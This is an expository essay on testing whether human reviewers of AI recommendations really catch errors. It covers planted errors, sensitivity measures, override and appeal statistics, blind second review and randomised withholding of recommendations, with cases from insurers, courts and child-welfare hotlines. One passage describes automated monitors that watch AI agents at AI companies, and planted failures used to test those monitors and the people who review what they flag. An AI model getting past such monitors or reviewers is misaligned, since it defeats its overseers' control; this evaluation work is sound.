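Suppose Anna and Ben each review 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong. Anna catches 40 errors and wrongly overrides about 48 correct recommendations. Ben catches about 48 errors and wrongly overrides 380 correct recommendations. Compared with Anna, he makes more than 40 extra false overrides for each extra error he catches. That could still be worthwhile if missed errors do far more harm than false overrides. The sensitivity score doesn't account for the harm each kind of mistake does, so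 the organisation has to look at both rates and decide which mistakes it would rather have.

Anna's lead is also less secure than it looks. The formula for d′ assumes that impressions vary as much among wrong recommendations as among correct ones. In baggage screening, they seem to vary more when a weapon is present, perhaps because some weapons are much easier to see than others. When Sterchi and colleagues told 31 screeners to be readier to reject bags, their d′ fell, although the instruction should not have made them any worse at seeing weapons. A different measure stayed constant:

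dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(catch rate) − s × z(false override rate)]

s allows for the unequal variation, and setting s to 1 gives d′ again. Studies of baggage screening put s at about 0.5 or 0.6. With s at 0.6, Anna scores 2.22 and Ben 2.18, which is nearly a tie. With s at 0.5, Ben is ahead, with 2.24 to Anna's 2.10.

AI errors also range from obvious to subtle, so a bank may well face the same problem. It could estimate s for its own officers by having them rate their confidence in each decision. More simply, it could compare catch rates only between officers with similar false override rates.

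Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, calculate that 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases give a standard error of about 0.25 for d′. With that many cases each, even the gap of 0.6 between Anna and Ben could be due to chance. In their example, using 400 correct cases instead of 100 lowers the standard error to 0.16. Correct cases are usually easier to prepare than convincing errors, so this is a fairly easy improvement.

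### What a low score can mean

A low catch rate shows that errors get through, but not why. Gan and Gan suggest testing people both with and without their usual automated help. If the bank's officers catch 80 per cent of planted errors without the system's recommendation but only 50 per cent with it, they probably defer to the system too much. If they catch 50 per cent either way, they may lack knowledge, time or a crucial document. The two tests need different files of similar difficulty, because officers may remember cases they have already seen.

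### Who tests the reviewers of AI

Regular tests of this kind are common in some other fields. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), US clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside real patients' samples, and the regulator knows the test samples' results but the laboratories do not. Nuclear reactor operators practise with simulated emergencies.

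Advice to test AI reviewers with planted errors is more common than examples of organisations doing it. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping exercises" as one option, in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI. This seems to test whether reviewers stick to a correct judgement under pressure, which is useful, but not whether they notice errors. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* recommends monthly or quarterly checks with known wrong outputs, depending on the risk. Coney recommends planted errors to banks, but American Banker does not name a bank that uses them. Anthropic's experiment is the clearest example by an AI company, but it was a single study with hired testers. No organisation appears to have published results from a continuing programme that tests its own staff.

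Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describe this gap at the leading AI companies. Automated monitors there watch what AI agents do and pass suspicious cases to people. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them. Apollo has planted failures to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flagged cases.

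They propose that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the people. This share can be high even when a reviewer's own catch rate is also high. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws, its monitor sends 60 of them to a reviewer, and she catches 48. Her catch rate is 80 per cent, yet 52 of the 100 flaws get through. Even if she caught all 60, the other 40 would get through because she never sees them.

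## What review records can show, and what a randomised comparison adds

Planting errors takes preparation, whereas most organisations already log overrides, review times, written reasons, escalations and appeals. These records can reveal a plainly nominal review, but they are much weaker evidence that a review is real. Most of the figures can also improve without any change in the review itself.

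### Two reviewers with the same override rate

A reviewer overrides a recommendation either because she has caught an error or because she has wrongly rejected a correct one. Her override rate is therefore

error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate

Suppose an AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, and two reviewers each handle 10,000 of its recommendations. Reviewer A catches 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of the correct recommendations. Reviewer B catches 10 per cent and wrongly overrides 2.43 per cent.

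| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 160 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 98 of 9,800 | 238 of 9,800 |
| All overrides | 258 (2.6%) | 258 (2.6%) |
| Final errors | 138 (1.4%) | 418 (4.2%) |

The AI alone would have made 200 errors, so A removes nearly a third of them and B more than doubles the total. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the two reviewers apart. The calculation assumes that every caught error is corrected and that every false override turns a correct decision into a wrong one. If A notices a wrong refusal but then approves the wrong amount, her results are worse than the table suggests.

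An organisation can learn more from the override rate if it also knows the AI's error rate, for instance from experts rechecking a random sample of cases. The catch rate is at most the override rate divided by the error rate. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and an officer overrides 1 per cent, she catches at most a tenth of the errors.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing". Whether that follows depends on how many cases the reviewer has seen. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of its errors and never overrides a correct decision has a 45 per cent chance of overriding nothing in 50 cases. In 500 cases, the chance is about 1 in 3,000.

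The override rate is also easy to game. If a manager demands that officers override at least 2 per cent of cases, the officers can reject a few recommendations at random each week, and the team will start to resemble reviewer B.

### Time, reasons and escalations

A very short review time can rule out a real review, as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial did, but a long one proves little. The number of cases is also a poor guide to how much time reviewers need, because cases vary in size. Naito compares a patent application with three claims and a ten-page specification to one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. Comparing the time spent on each file with its length is better. An officer who spends forty seconds each on a three-page file and a ninety-page one is probably not reading the second.

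Employers can distort review times. Nurses who answer Kaiser Permanente's advice lines say managers routinely criticise them for calls longer than 15 minutes, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026). The nurses were not reviewing AI output, but if reviewers faced similar pressure, their times would mostly reflect their employer's limit.

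A written reason is good evidence of real review when it mentions something in the file that the recommendation left out, such as the burst pipe at the bakery, but poor evidence when it merely repeats the recommendation. naviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, 85, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the prediction when asserting that she had recovered enough, according to STAT's reporting (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT*). Her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help.

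*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. But a language model can now write a specific-sounding reason in seconds. An auditor could instead ask a reviewer to talk through a few of the previous day's decisions.

Escalations, in which a reviewer passes a case to someone more senior, are harder to interpret. There may be none because the cases were easy or the supervisors are unwelcoming, while a large number may come from careful reviewers or from reviewers who just want somebody else to take the blame. Checking how often the senior person changes the result is more informative.

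### Appeals give a rough minimum

In June 2024, 19 companies that run Medicare Advantage plans denied 12 per cent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the US health department's inspector general, found that patients and their providers appealed 18 per cent of these denials. The companies overturned 95 per cent of the appealed denials, and 97 per cent of the appealed denials made by naviHealth.

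Out of every 1,000 denials, 180 led to an appeal and the companies reversed 171, just over 17 per cent of all denials. Nobody reviewed the other 820 again. As with Cigna's appeals, some reversals may rest on new information, but a first review that is overturned this often on appeal needs investigating, whether the cause is the reviewers, the rules or missing information. The figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm played a part.

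Appeals mostly reveal wrongful denials, since people rarely appeal when an insurer wrongly approves their request. An organisation can also improve its appeal figures without improving its decisions. If it makes appealing slower or more confusing, fewer people will appeal, and if it rejects more appeals, its reversal rate will fall.

### A second reviewer who has not seen the answer

A blind second review does not depend on who complains. The organisation draws a random sample of closed cases, removes the recommendation and the first reviewer's decision, and asks another expert to decide each case. A third expert settles any differences. Suppose a bank does this with 500 files on which an officer agreed with the system. The second reviewer reaches a different answer on 40, and the third finds that the system was wrong on 15 of those. At least 3 per cent of the officer's agreements were therefore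 mistakes.

This is a minimum because the second reviewer can miss the same errors. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how often this might happen. They used ten existing sets of decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. They calculated what would have happened if a person and an AI had judged each case separately and a second person, who had seen neither answer, had settled their disagreements. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI 53 per cent of the time. People and AI seem to find many of the same cases hard, so a blind reviewer's agreement is weak evidence that the AI's recommendation on a hard case was correct.

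Berger and colleagues propose this arrangement as a way of working, not as a test. It was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than the usual one, in which the AI advises a person who then decides. Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right (77 per cent of the total). Where the AI was wrong, the new arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than the usual one. An organisation that wants the highest average accuracy might therefore adopt it, but one that employs reviewers mainly to catch the AI's errors has reason to hesitate. The new arrangement would also require a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

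### Hiding the recommendation at random

A reviewer who agrees with the AI may have followed it, or may have reached the same answer independently. To separate the two, an organisation can have the AI record a recommendation for every case but show it to the reviewer in only a random share of cases. It can then compare how often reviewers' decisions match the AI's recommendations when they are shown and when they are hidden.

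Researchers did this in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash to be released before trial or can simply sign a promise to return. A scoring tool recommended one or the other. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report these interim results:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
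|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision matched it | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge would have agreed with the tool about 70 per cent of the time without seeing its recommendation. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the 75.5 per cent figure alone could wrongly suggest that the judge usually followed the tool. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool alone would probably have done worse than the judge. The trial covered a single judge, but the small effect is typical. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, finds that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

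Measuring accuracy in a trial like this is difficult because nobody learns what would have happened after the opposite decision. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose a bank randomly divides 2,000 applicants into two groups of 1,000. The number in each group who would repay a loan, G, is unknown, but it will be about the same in both groups.

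- Recommendation hidden: officers grant 700 loans, of which 630 are repaid and 70 are not. They have wrongly refused G − 630 people, so their mistakes total 70 + G − 630 = G − 560.
- Recommendation shown: officers grant 680 loans, of which 625 are repaid and 55 are not. Their mistakes total 55 + G − 625 = G − 570.

The officers made 10 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants when they saw the recommendation, and the bank can work this out without knowing G. The calculation counts a bad loan and a wrong refusal as equally serious. It also assumes that the recommendation affects repayment only through the officer's decision. With groups this small, a difference of 10 per 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

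An AI tool can also improve outcomes without reviewers following it more often, so agreement rates can miss its benefit. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a trial with US child protection teams who decided which reported families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for a random share of 4,681 reports. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in that group, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the children with high scores. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family.

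### When reliance grows over time

When recommendations are hidden case by case, an officer who has relied on the AI for months may read less carefully even in the cases where she sees no recommendation. Those cases then no longer show how well she would work without an AI, and the comparison underestimates the harm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated use.

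They propose randomising people instead of cases. Some reviewers always see the recommendations and some never do, while others start or stop at staggered times. The organisation can then measure three things separately:

- The immediate effect compares people seeing recommendations for the first time with people who have never seen them.
- The habituation effect compares people who have seen them all along with people seeing them for the first time.
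- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the recommendations with people who never had them.

The first two add up to the overall effect. If recommendations raise accuracy by 6 points on the first day, and months of use lower it by 9, the overall effect is a loss of 3 points. A short pilot would find only the gain. Measuring the skilling effect would also provide some of the missing evidence on whether AI weakens reviewers' abilities.

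This design needs many reviewers, so a bank with six loan officers could not use it. It also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout the trial, which is unrealistic for products that suppliers update every few months.

### Opposite recommendations on the same file

A more direct test is to give two groups of reviewers the same closed file, with the recommendation "grant" for one group and "refuse" for the other. This changes the recommendation itself, whereas the experiment with Greek teachers changed only the label on a mark. The test can't be run on live cases, because half of the recommendations on clear-cut files are deliberately wrong.

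If 70 per cent of officers refuse when the screen shows a recommendation to refuse, and 25 per cent refuse when it shows a recommendation to lend, the change in recommendation has shifted the refusal rate by 45 percentage points. If decisions depended only on the file, the difference would be about zero. The files should have clear right answers, because following advice on a borderline case can be sensible. Officers who know they are in a test may read more carefully than usual, so the influence in ordinary work could be larger.

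A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced something similar in live cases. Staff at a child-welfare hotline there decide which calls to investigate, with help from a risk score between 1 and 20. For a time, the fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had seen with recalculated ones.

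When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of calls whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. They could not tell these calls apart by the displayed score, so they must have used other information. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate these calls. They investigated 66 per cent of all flagged calls and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. This difference is smaller, perhaps because many of the families flagged by mistake still had a high true risk.

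The hotline staff could still hear what the caller reported and look up the original records, and they had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this helped, but they could not test it. The fault was also not random, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide. The case is still a good example of review that worked under real conditions.

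### Whether an override takes effect

Catching an error achieves nothing if the original decision goes ahead anyway. An organisation can test its reviewers' authority by sampling, say, 50 past overrides and tracing each one to the final letter or payment. It should check whether anyone quietly restored the system's answer, and how long the correction took.

The next step is to find out what happened to reviewers who overrode the system, by checking appraisals, bonuses and departures and talking to reviewers who have left. A manager may reasonably criticise a wrong override, so the fair comparison is between how the organisation treats reviewers who wrongly overrode the system and how it treats those who wrongly agreed with it.

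naviHealth shows why the formal rules are not enough. The company told STAT that its prediction tool was a guide and was "not used to make coverage determinations". Yet staff had to keep patients' stays close to its predictions, and when employees argued that a patient needed more time, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm, according to Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Tracing those objections to their outcomes would have exposed the problem more quickly than reading the policy. In Allegheny County, by contrast, about a third of the flagged calls led to no investigation, so staff there could clearly get a disagreement approved.

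### Two proposals for testing reviewers

Two papers from July 2026 try to turn tests like these into a standard. Kasneci and Kasneci want organisations to replace the claim that a human is in the loop with "explicit tests of reviewing power". They would set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions and check afterwards whether reviewers had actually been able to change outcomes. Ghanem, who writes about software security, lists seven conditions for effective review and a measure for each:

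| Condition | Measure |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when working without AI |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available, and length of the queue |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judging first | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded beforehand, and how often it differs from the AI's |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time, and override rate against the AI's error rate |
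| Independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to stop the system | Time taken to stop it in a drill |

The list is practical, but it includes no measure of whether reviewers are penalised for disagreeing with the AI. A reviewer who reports to a separate department can still miss her target each time she overrides it. Kasneci and Kasneci do include organisational protection but suggest no specific way to measure it.

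Ghanem also proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the AI's own errors with how often she misses errors planted independently. If the reviewer misses 50 per cent of the AI's errors and 20 per cent of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5, and she is weakest on the kinds of case the AI gets wrong. Her score on the planted errors alone would then greatly overstate how well she catches the AI's errors.

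Neither paper reports new data. Ghanem presents two of the central ideas as untested hypotheses. The first is that reviewers share more of the AI's errors when they see its answer first. The second is that, at high volume, auditing a sample catches more errors than approving every action. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, notes that most independent evaluations of oversight have been done under simulated conditions. The court and child protection trials are exceptions, but they tested whether a recommendation helps people decide, not whether a compulsory reviewer catches an AI's errors. Until an organisation has tested its reviewers, it could at least follow *READY or Not* (2026), which treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption.

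### From the cheapest test to the most informative

An organisation can start with the test that takes the least work and stop testing as soon as it finds a serious fault. If reviewers have only ten seconds per file, for example, there is little point in running a randomised trial.

| Test | What it takes | Redesign the review if |
|---|---|---|
| Compare working hours with cases closed | A few hours | Reviewers could not have read the files |
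| Trace past overrides | A few days | Overrides fail to take effect, or reviewers suffer for making them |
| Blind second review of a random sample | Expert time for several hundred files | Reviewers approved many errors that a second person could find |
| Planted errors and correct cases | Months of preparation and testing | Reviewers miss most errors, or make more than they correct |
| Opposite recommendations on the same files | Staff time away from live work | Decisions on clear files change with the recommendation |
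| Random or staggered withholding | Thousands of cases and, ideally, many reviewers | Seeing recommendations makes decisions worse, or accuracy falls with use |

After a redesign, the organisation should repeat the test that exposed the fault, and stop relying on the review if false overrides still do at least as much harm as the caught errors would have done. Reviewer B makes 238 false overrides and catches 20 errors, so her work is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about 12 times as much harm as a false override. That might be true where the AI looks for cancer, but probably not where it sorts customer complaints.

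A review can pass this test and still be too weak to rely on. If the AI errs in 2 per cent of cases, a reviewer who catches 10 per cent of those errors and never overrides a correct recommendation reduces the final error rate only to 1.8 per cent. An organisation that would not let the AI decide alone at 2 per cent should not accept 1.8 per cent just because a person reviewed the decisions. It needs more effective review, a more accurate AI system, or people who decide the cases themselves.
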